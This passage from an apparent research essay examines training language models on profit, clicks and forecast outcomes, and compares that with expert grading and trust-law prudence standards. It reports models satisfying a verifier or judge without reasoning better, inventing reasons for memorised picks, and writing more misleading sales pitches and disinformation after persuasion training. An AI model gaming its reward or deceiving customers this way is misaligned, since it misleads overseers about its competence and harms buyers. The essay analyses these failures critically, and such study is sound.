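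A model may also learn to satisfy the judge without reasoning better. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied verifiers that accept some wrong answers. Suppose training raises the share of answers that a verifier accepts from 50 to 70 percent, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20 to 50 percent. The reward rises, but correct answers fall from 40 to 35 percent of all answers. Moya and colleagues prove that this can't be detected from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

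Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers. A person can check whether a figure in the model's reasoning appears in the news, but can't look up whether buying a share was a good decision. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed point and say it is unknown whether longer training would teach the model to fool their judge.

### What Trade-R1 achieved

The test covered July to October 2025. The table gives returns in percent and averages over five repetitions for the Qwen3-8B versions.

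| | China: return | China: Sharpe ratio | China: reasoning | US: return | US: Sharpe ratio | US: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 17.9 | 3.31 | – | 10.4 | 2.42 | – |
| Untrained model | 32.6 | 2.79 | 0.90 | 16.9 | 2.18 | 0.77 |
| Returns only | 37.6 | 3.03 | 0.44 | 12.6 | 1.71 | 0.66 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4 | 3.07 | 0.96 | 11.4 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Scaled return | 37.8 | 3.04 | 0.97 | 15.3 | 1.95 | 0.78 |

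In China, training on returns alone raised the return by 5 points but halved the reasoning score. Sun and colleagues infer that the model had memorised past winners and invented reasons for buying them. It may have, but the score could also have fallen because the reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. A better test would be to change the news and check whether the model still bought the same shares.

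Adding the judge restored the reasoning score, as expected, since the two combined rewards trained the model to raise it. The higher score shows that the model learned to score well with the judge on new data, but not that it became a better investor.

The higher Chinese returns also came with more risk. The index had a better Sharpe ratio than any version of the model. The trained versions lost 11 to 12 percent from their highest point to their lowest, compared with 4 percent for the index.

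In the US, every trained version earned less on average than the untrained model. The scaled version came closest, falling short by 1.6 points, which is only about 0.6 standard errors based on the variation across the five repetitions. Its lead over the version trained on returns alone is about 1.4 standard errors. The claim that the scaled version works better across markets therefore remains unproven.

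All five repetitions traded through the same four months, so the variation among them doesn't measure how the results would differ in other months. The test contains only about eight separate ten-day windows. It may also have overlapped slightly with training, because the ten-day returns for the last days of June depend on prices in July. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method in several kinds of market.

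### Being right more often and earning less

A developer can make the reward less noisy by scoring whether a forecast was right instead of how much it earned. In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose one of five actions, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". They determined the right action for a share on a given day from its returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, calculated from smoothed prices. They divided each return by the share's recent volatility and combined the results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

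For example, if the three returns are 2, 3 and 1 percent and the volatility is 2 percent, the combined figure is

0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.15.

The highest 15 percent of these figures count as "strong buy" and the lowest 3 percent as "strong sell". Besides market outcomes, training rewards a clear structure and claims backed by quotations.

In a backtest of June to August 2024, the trained model earned an average of 5.0 percent across five large US companies and an S&P 500 fund, compared with 3.2 percent for GPT-4.1. Three months is far too short a period for such a gap to show skill. Xiao and colleagues excluded those months from the training data, which otherwise ran from January 2024 to May 2025, so the model could have learned about that summer from later news.

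Their results also show that accuracy can be a poor guide to profit. On Meta's shares, o3-mini was right 73 percent of the time and earned 2.1 percent, while the trained model was right 50 percent of the time and earned 5.1 percent. On Amazon's shares, LLaMA-3.3 was right 59 percent of the time and lost 0.9 percent.

*The Losing Winner* describes a clearer case. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small model, to predict whether the Bitcoin market would be rising, flat or falling the next day. Training made the predictions significantly more accurate, but in simulated trading the model earned less than it had before training.

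A model rewarded for predicting whether a price will rise or fall can be right more often than another model and still make less money, because a correct prediction earns the same reward whether the price moves by 1 percent or 10. For example, a model that gains 1 percent on seven days out of ten and loses 4 percent on the other three loses 5 percentage points in total. One that gains 4 percent on four days and loses 1 percent on the other six gains 10 points.

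The "flat" category also lets a model be accurate without earning anything. If half of all days are flat, a model that always predicts "flat" is right half the time but never trades. One that always predicts "rising" may be right on only 30 percent of days, but its return matches Bitcoin's.

A few large moves can matter more than months of small ones. *An Adaptive Multi Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025) gives the example of early January 2021, when Bitcoin rose from about $29,000 to over $40,000 in less than a week. A trader who missed that week would have forgone a gain of 38 percent but gotten only a few predictions wrong.

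*Towards Smarter Trading*, a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Washington, instead rewards a model for making a profit, choosing sensible position sizes and limiting losses. This reward reflects the size of each gain or loss, but it is noisier than a simple right-or-wrong score.

### Training on resolved forecasts

Prediction markets offer far more separate outcomes than a year of share prices. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and in a larger experiment added 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, p. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score:

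reward = −(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This reward encourages honest probabilities. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent loses 0.21 on average, while forecasts of 50 and 100 percent lose 0.25 and 0.30.

But the standard training procedure made the model overconfident because it divides scores by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and the model gives forecasts of 90 and 99 percent. The higher forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.17 if it doesn't, so the lower one is better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. Training then pushes the model towards 99 percent nine times out of ten and back towards 90 percent only once, with equal force. With the division, 39 percent of forecasts were within 10 points of 0 or 100 percent, compared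 with 8 percent without it.

Trade-R1 uses the same division. Suppose one kind of answer beats another by 1 point in nine windows and loses by 20 in the tenth. It is 1.1 points worse on average, but the division makes its one loss the same size as each of its nine wins. Training could therefore teach a model to take risks like Leo's without anyone intending it.

Turtel and colleagues tested their best version on 1,265 questions that came after all the training questions had been resolved. They combined seven forecasts for each question.

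| Forecaster | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The improvement from training is statistically significant, and the large number of questions makes it much stronger evidence than four months of share returns. However, many of the 1,265 questions probably concerned the same news stories, so they aren't all independent tests.

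The trained model also made $52 in simulated bets of one share per question, compared with $39 for o1. The model could profit from a market more accurate than itself because a bet only has to be on the right side of the price. For example, the price might imply a 60 percent chance and the model might predict 90 percent when the true chance is 70 percent. The market is closer to the truth, but buying a share for 61 cents, including costs, still earns 9 cents on average.

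If the bets were independent, the $52 profit would be nearly four standard errors above zero, but the $13 lead over o1 could easily be luck. The simulation assumed that someone would sell a share at one cent above the last quoted price, which may not hold in a market with few traders.

Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question only once. With repeated passes, it memorised the outcomes and did much worse on new questions, so reusing old outcomes is no substitute for collecting new ones.

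Later work also tries to train models to search for information. *FutureWorld* (2026) notes that the earlier model received only headlines that someone else had collected, and proposes training on a continuous supply of live questions. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a model with 35 billion parameters learned to search less, going from 3.8 attempts per forecast to 2.25. Its accuracy rose, and its calibration error fell by 31 percent.

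### Advertising text trained on clicks

Businesses can collect outcomes even faster from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text. Meta first used old advertisements with the same picture and target audience but different wording to train a reward model, which predicts which of two texts will get more clicks per view. Meta then trained AdLlama on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for writing too much.

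In a trial from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated selected advertisements. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. The 95 percent interval for that increase runs from 0.7 to 13 percent, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

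Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their text. Since Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, part of the increase in clicks may have come from the larger choice of versions rather than from better writing.

The trial doesn't show whether advertisers made more profit. Jiang and colleagues say that purchases are the real goal but are so rare that they make a much noisier score. Suppose 2 percent of people who click on the older text buy. In 100,000 views, the older text gets 3,100 clicks and 62 sales. AdLlama's text gets 3,300 clicks, but if the extra visitors are less interested and only 1.88 percent of all its visitors buy, it also produces 62 sales. An advertiser who pays for each click would then pay more for the same number of sales.

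In this example, measuring purchases with the same percentage error as clicks would take about 50 times as many views. Training on clicks is therefore reasonable, but the claim that AdLlama substantially improved advertisers' return on investment needs evidence about sales.

### Simulated buyers and false claims

Training for sales can also make a model less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches for electronic products, using 1,024 product descriptions from Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers who chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitch. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' comments.

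El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o checked each pitch for misrepresentation of the product.

| Model and method | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, imitation | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
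| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

According to the study's summary, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 is how many percentage points Llama's win rate was above 50 percent after imitation training, not an increase in sales. The 14 percent is the relative rise in misleading pitches after text feedback, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more per thousand.

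With one pitch per product, that would be an increase from about 23 to 27 misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. All four versions became less truthful, but Qwen's truthfulness fell more while its sales barely rose, so the results don't show that false claims persuaded the customers.

El and Zou found a much larger effect when they trained models to write popular social media posts. After text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, but Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Such training therefore doesn't affect all models the same way.

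The persuasion did carry over to people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback 520 times, or 56 percent. However, they said which pitch would make them more likely to buy without spending any money.

Simulated customers also never receive the product. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real buyer might return the case. Suppose a seller earns $5 per sale, and each return costs $10 in total. A false claim that brings in six extra sales earns $30, but three extra returns cancel the gain. A reward based only on sales omits the cost of returns, much as Vending-Bench may omit the future customers an agent loses by refusing refunds.

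### When this kind of training is more likely to work

A monetary reward is most useful when a model can make many independent attempts. A test needs about 120,000 views of each text to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent. A large website can collect these views quickly, and one user's decision to click has little effect on another's. Someone who trains a model on ten-day share returns gets only about 25 new ten-day periods a year.

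Fast feedback makes it possible to collect outcomes before the market or customers change. Shorter holding periods would give a share-picking model more feedback but also raise its trading costs. At 0.3 points for each purchase and sale, replacing the whole portfolio every ten trading days costs about 7.5 points a year, while replacing it daily costs about 75.

Xiao and colleagues ruled out high-frequency trading because language models respond too slowly. They chose holding periods of about a week, which give the model time to reason but provide far fewer outcomes to learn from than market making would.

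Each attempt should also risk little money, because a model has to try some bad ideas to learn which ones are good. If a click is worth $1, showing 120,000 people the worse of two advertisements costs about $240. A company can afford many such tests, but it can't afford to buy a hundred competitors to learn which acquisitions are mistakes. Small stakes also keep one result from dominating the reward, as CoreWeave's did in the portfolio of five shares.

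Even when all three conditions are met, the developer has to check that the reward tracks profit. For example, a company that trains on clicks every day could keep showing the old text to a holdout group, then compare the two groups' purchases after several months, minus returns and advertising costs.

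## What is still left to expert judgment

Before people can use a profit figure to judge skill, they have to choose a benchmark, decide how many trials to count, and judge whether the market has changed. They also have to look for risks that haven't yet caused a loss and decide what conduct they won't accept, however profitable it is. Two competent people can make these decisions differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same record.

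### One record, two reviewers

Suppose a pension fund asks two reviewers, Ines and Paul, whether to hire Vera, who runs a share fund. Over nine years, Vera beat a broad index by an average of 4 percentage points a year after fees, and her lead had a volatility of 6 points. Both reviewers have the same returns and do the arithmetic correctly.

| Decision | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The broad index, which the pension fund would otherwise buy | An index of small companies, because Vera mostly buys those |
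| Number of trials | One, because Vera has run only this fund | Twelve, because her employer started twelve funds and closed the other eleven |
| Has the market changed? | No. She led by 6 points a year for five years and 1.5 for the last four, which could be luck | Yes. Rivals have copied her method, so the last four years are the better guide |
| Hidden risk | Small: 15 percent of the fund is in rarely traded shares, which is normal for small companies | Serious: Vera values those shares herself |
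| Conduct | Acceptable: one of her companies raised the price of an old medicine tenfold, which was legal | Unacceptable for the same reason, legal or not |

Ines divides 4 by 6/√9 and gets a t-statistic of 2.0, which passes the usual test. Paul finds that Vera led the small-company index by only 2.5 points, with a volatility of 5, so his t-statistic is 1.5. The best of twelve independent funds with no skill would reach about 1.6 on average. Ines recommends hiring Vera, and Paul recommends against it.

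An independent valuer could settle some of this by pricing the rarely traded shares. If they were worth 20 percent less than Vera reports, the fund would be worth 3 percent less, or about a third of a percentage point for each of the nine years. Paul also has the better argument about trials, since the employer would have offered the pension fund whichever of the twelve had survived.

The other disagreements are harder to settle. The drop from 6 points to 1.5 is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the returns fit both views of the market. The choice of benchmark depends partly on what the pension fund could have bought without Vera, much as it does in the dispute over Buffett's record. Data on returns cannot show whether it is acceptable to profit from the medicine.

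### Judging the decision instead of the result

The reviewers could also read the notes that Vera wrote before each purchase. This would be a process judgment, an assessment of how she made each decision given what she could have known at the time, regardless of the outcome. Her returns give the reviewers one average lead over nine years, but her notes may cover several hundred decisions. Such notes can also reveal a danger before it causes a loss. Leo, the unskilled manager who sold options, has the same returns as the skilled Ruth while his luck lasts, but he could not explain his profits without mentioning the options.

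In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) make a similar case for AI. They describe 44 agents that divide money among 18 asset classes and give written reasons at each step, within limits that people set in a written policy. They say that nobody can cleanly backtest such a system because its models have already learned what markets did, so they present a trial run from March 2026 as an example of a documented process, not as evidence of good performance. The final portfolio had an expected volatility of 7.5 percent, below the policy's target of 8 to 12 percent, and the system reports such departures to the investment committee in a memo.

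The same run shows how little a written reason can prove. The agents voted on 21 ways of building a portfolio, ranking maximum diversification first and weighting assets by their market value 19th. The agent that made the final decision then gave market-value weighting the largest share of the portfolio, 11.1 percent, and maximum diversification only 3.1 percent. Ang and colleagues explain that the vote measured the respect of the other agents, while the final step favoured methods close to the average of all 21. That may be sensible, but the agent could have written an equally fluent memo in favour of following the vote. Ang and colleagues also warn that a committee may approve the memos without really examining them, and that agents built on the same model may share the same errors.

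### Outcome bias

Reviewers find it hard to ignore the outcome of a decision once they know it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 40 students about a man who could take $200 or gamble on an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. The students knew the odds and that the man had no further information. They rated the quality of his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30.

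| What the man did | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled | Won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gambled | Won nothing | −6.5 |
| Took the $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| Took the $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

The first two rows describe the same decision, as do the last two. Across all the gambles in the experiment, a win raised the rating by about 10 points on average. In an earlier experiment with medical decisions, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it shouldn't, but they still rated decisions higher when the patient did well.

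That experiment had only 20 participants, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of it with 692 people online. Each person read one version of a case in which a patient or his doctor chose a heart operation with an 8 percent risk of death. Those who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read that it failed. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.21 to 1.08). A pension fund can avoid much of this bias if its reviewers grade a manager's notes before they see her returns.

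These experiments don't show that reviewers should ignore returns. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. This is usually the case in investing, where nobody can look up the true odds. Suppose a trader writes down a 70 percent chance of success for each of 20 independent bets and wins only eight. If her odds were right, the chance of winning eight or fewer would be about 0.5 percent. The outcomes therefore count against her forecasting, even though any one of the losing bets may have been a good decision.

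### Prudence without hindsight

US law already requires courts to judge trustees, who manage money for other people, by their process. Nearly all 50 states had adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law from 1994, by the end of 2023, according to Financial History's *The Overlooked Obligation to Evaluate Return on Investment Fees* (2024). North Carolina's version, in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Reviewing compliance*, bases the test on the facts at the time of the trustee's decision, "and not by hindsight". New Hampshire's version, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance*, goes further. It bases the test on the trustee's conduct rather than the return, and does not treat failure to match an index as evidence of a breach.

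The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), a bill to adopt the model law, reproduces the official comments on it. They explain that trustees are not insurers, and that some sensible investments will lose money. A trustee must instead

- make a reasonable effort to check the facts;
- diversify, unless there is a special reason not to;
- keep costs reasonable;
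- choose a level of risk that suits the people the trust is for.

A court judges each investment as part of the whole portfolio, so a risky share may be a prudent purchase alongside safer assets. The comments also cite a California case in which trustees lent money against land without an appraisal and relied on an unaudited financial statement. The court held them liable for the losses. They would have had a much better defence if they had made proper checks and the borrower had still defaulted.

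Company directors have similar protection under the business judgment rule. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was good for the company. In 2009, a Delaware court used this rule to dismiss claims that Citigroup's directors were liable for failing to foresee the bank's losses on risky mortgages.

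A good result doesn't excuse a bad process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent in agreeing to sell the company for $55 a share, even though the market price was about $37. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement or getting a proper valuation, so they couldn't know whether $55 was enough.

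These rules determine who is liable for a loss, and following them takes much less than skill. A trustee can follow all of them and have an alpha of zero. A court can reasonably accept that, but a trustee's compliance gives an investor no reason to pay high fees.

### Rules on advertising a backtest

Backtests involve a different kind of hindsight, because an adviser can design a strategy after seeing which ones would have worked. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) describes the regulator's earlier position, which was that a backtest may mislead investors unless the adviser discloses this limitation. Troutman Pepper's *The SEC’s New Marketing Rule* (2022) gives 4 November 2022 as the date from which advisers had to follow the current rule. The rule treats a backtest as hypothetical performance, and an adviser who advertises one must

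- have policies to make sure that the figures are relevant to the likely finances and goals of the intended audience;
- explain the criteria and assumptions behind the calculation;
- explain the risks and limits of relying on it, or offer to do so if the audience consists of investors in private funds.

The adviser must also show returns after fees wherever it shows returns before fees. The requirement to give one-, five- and ten-year figures doesn't apply to hypothetical performance.

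The SEC's first case under the rule shows why the assumptions matter. In August 2023 it charged Titan, an adviser that had advertised a yearly return of up to 2,700 percent for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that three weeks of results from a hypothetical account would continue for a year. A three-week gain of about 21 percent, compounded over a year, would produce such a figure.

The rule doesn't set a minimum t-statistic or expressly require the adviser to say how many strategies it tried. An adviser who picked the best of 500 backtests arguably has to disclose this as part of the criteria, but investors would be wise to ask. The conditions also have exceptions. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Modernized Investment Adviser Marketing Rule Governing Advertisements and Solicitation* (2020) notes that the main definition of an advertisement excludes hypothetical performance that an investor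 requests unprompted, or that an adviser shows a private-fund investor one-on-one. Antifraud laws still apply in both cases.

Even for real portfolios, SEC staff have left open whether a Sharpe ratio counts as "performance". Under their 2025 guidance, an adviser may advertise a ratio calculated before fees if the adviser clearly labels it and shows the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees at least as prominently. For a fund that earns 8 points above cash before fees with a volatility of 10, a 2 percent fee reduces the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6.

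### How well experts choose managers

Judging a process is useful only if the judges can recognise a good one. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied biased judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as firefighters, agreed on two requirements for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They gave stock picking as an example of work that doesn't meet these requirements, and warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

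Choosing fund managers poses the same problem as picking stocks, with even slower feedback. But Kahneman and Klein noted that a professional can be skilled at one part of a job and not another. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but bad at spotting fraud. Similarly, a reviewer may reliably notice when a fund has no independent valuer but be unable to tell which of two honest managers will do better.

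In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (2008), Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal studied about 8,800 decisions to hire a manager, made by some 3,400 US pension plans and similar investors between 1994 and 2003. The new managers had beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin before they were hired, but didn't do so afterwards. Investors who fired one manager and hired another would have done about as well if they had kept the one they fired.

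Recent returns seem to have strongly influenced the hiring, so this is evidence against judging managers by recent returns as much as against expert judgment. *Picking Winners?* (2016), by Tim Jenkinson, Howard Jones and Jose Vicente Martinez, comes closer to testing how well experts judge a manager's process. It used surveys from 1999 to 2011 in which investment consultants said which US share funds they recommended and how they rated them. The recommendations depended mainly on what the researchers call soft factors, such as whether a fund had capable managers and a consistent philosophy, and less on past returns.

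Investors moved a lot of money into the funds that consultants recommended, but Jenkinson and colleagues found no evidence that the recommendations added value. When they gave every fund equal weight, the recommended ones earned about 1 percentage point a year less than the others. Part of this gap may be due to size, since the recommended funds tended to be larger and good ideas are hard to scale up. The consultants may therefore have recognised some skilled managers whose funds had already grown too big for that skill to benefit investors who followed the advice.

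A pension fund that hires a consultant because it can't measure managers' skill will also find it hard to tell from results whether the consultant is good. Suppose her recommended funds beat the others by an average of half a point a year, and the difference has a volatility of 2 points. Her information ratio is then 0.25, and her expected t-statistic would reach 1.96 only after about 61 years.

### Why many AI tests use expert graders

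AI developers also rely on experts, even for finance and business. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including financial analysts and financial managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 reached about 71 percent on the same measure.

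Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, published its AI Productivity Index, or APEX, in October 2025. It has 200 tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, a list of points that a good answer should meet, and language models checked the answers against it. Two newer tests appeared in January 2026:

- *APEX-Agents*, also from Mercor, has 480 longer tasks in which an agent works with files and office software. The best model completed 24 percent of them at the time of release.
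- GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses OpenAI's tasks but has a language model compare the answers.

None of these tests measures whether a client made money. OpenAI says it wanted to test the work directly because economic figures such as adoption and growth lag behind what models can do. It also argues that the quality of professional work includes style, format and relevance as well as correctness. Mercor says that most AI tests don't measure economically valuable work. The complaint is fair, but Mercor benefits commercially if developers believe they need experts.

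A more basic problem with using profit to score much of this work is that it would mostly measure other people's decisions. Suppose an analyst values a company for a client who is considering buying it. A colleague can check the spreadsheet today, but the purchase may take five years to succeed or fail, and the client may ignore the analyst's advice.

Expert grades also depend on the grader and the scoring rule. In GDPval, two human graders agreed about 71 percent of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with humans about 66 percent of the time. Mercor's original index gives credit for each point an answer meets, while *APEX-Agents* requires an agent to meet every point. If an agent independently meets each of four points 90 percent of the time, it averages 90 percent under the first rule and 66 percent under the second.

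### Do rubrics reward convention?

The main objection to expert grading, made by Silver and Sutton, is that experts can't reward a strategy whose merit they fail to see. Trust law provides an example. According to the comments in the Maine Legislature bill, people once thought long-term bonds ideal for trusts and ordinary shares too risky. Inflation later showed that the bonds were riskier than they had seemed. Under a rubric from the earlier period, a portfolio might have lost marks for holding the shares that trusts now routinely own.

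The current law only partly solves this problem. It no longer bans particular investments, but according to the same comments, a prudent trustee behaves as others in a similar position would. A trustee who makes the same mistake as everyone else is therefore safer from a lawsuit than one who makes an unusual one.

Rubrics can depend less on agreement with the expert if they grade the work rather than the conclusion. A criterion such as "Recommends against buying the company" rewards agreement, while "Uses the debt figure from the latest accounts" leaves an agent free to reach a surprising answer if its facts are right. But a rubric with only criteria of the second kind can't distinguish a brilliant idea from a dull one, which a market might eventually do.

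### Does profit replace expert-made data?

Profit can replace expert grades when outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. Turtel and colleagues trained a forecasting model on thousands of resolved questions without having experts grade its answers, and Meta's advertising model learned from clicks. Share returns are too noisy for this, so Sun and colleagues added a language model to judge the reasoning. This reduced the need for experts to grade each answer, but people still had to choose the criteria it used.

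Experts also remain useful for ruling out unacceptable sales methods. A bank can train a model on sales, but it needs an expert to identify illegal or unfair claims before the model learns that they work. A few examples may be enough, so this takes much less expert time than grading every answer.

It is less clear whether experts can recognise an unusually good investment decision. A developer could test this by having them grade investment proposals before anyone knew the returns, then checking whether higher-graded proposals did better. If the grades had a correlation of 0.05 with later returns above a suitable benchmark, the developer would need about 1,540 independent proposals for an expected t-statistic of 1.96. A large investment firm might have that many in its files, but a pension fund that hires three managers a year would take more than 500 years to make that many decisions.
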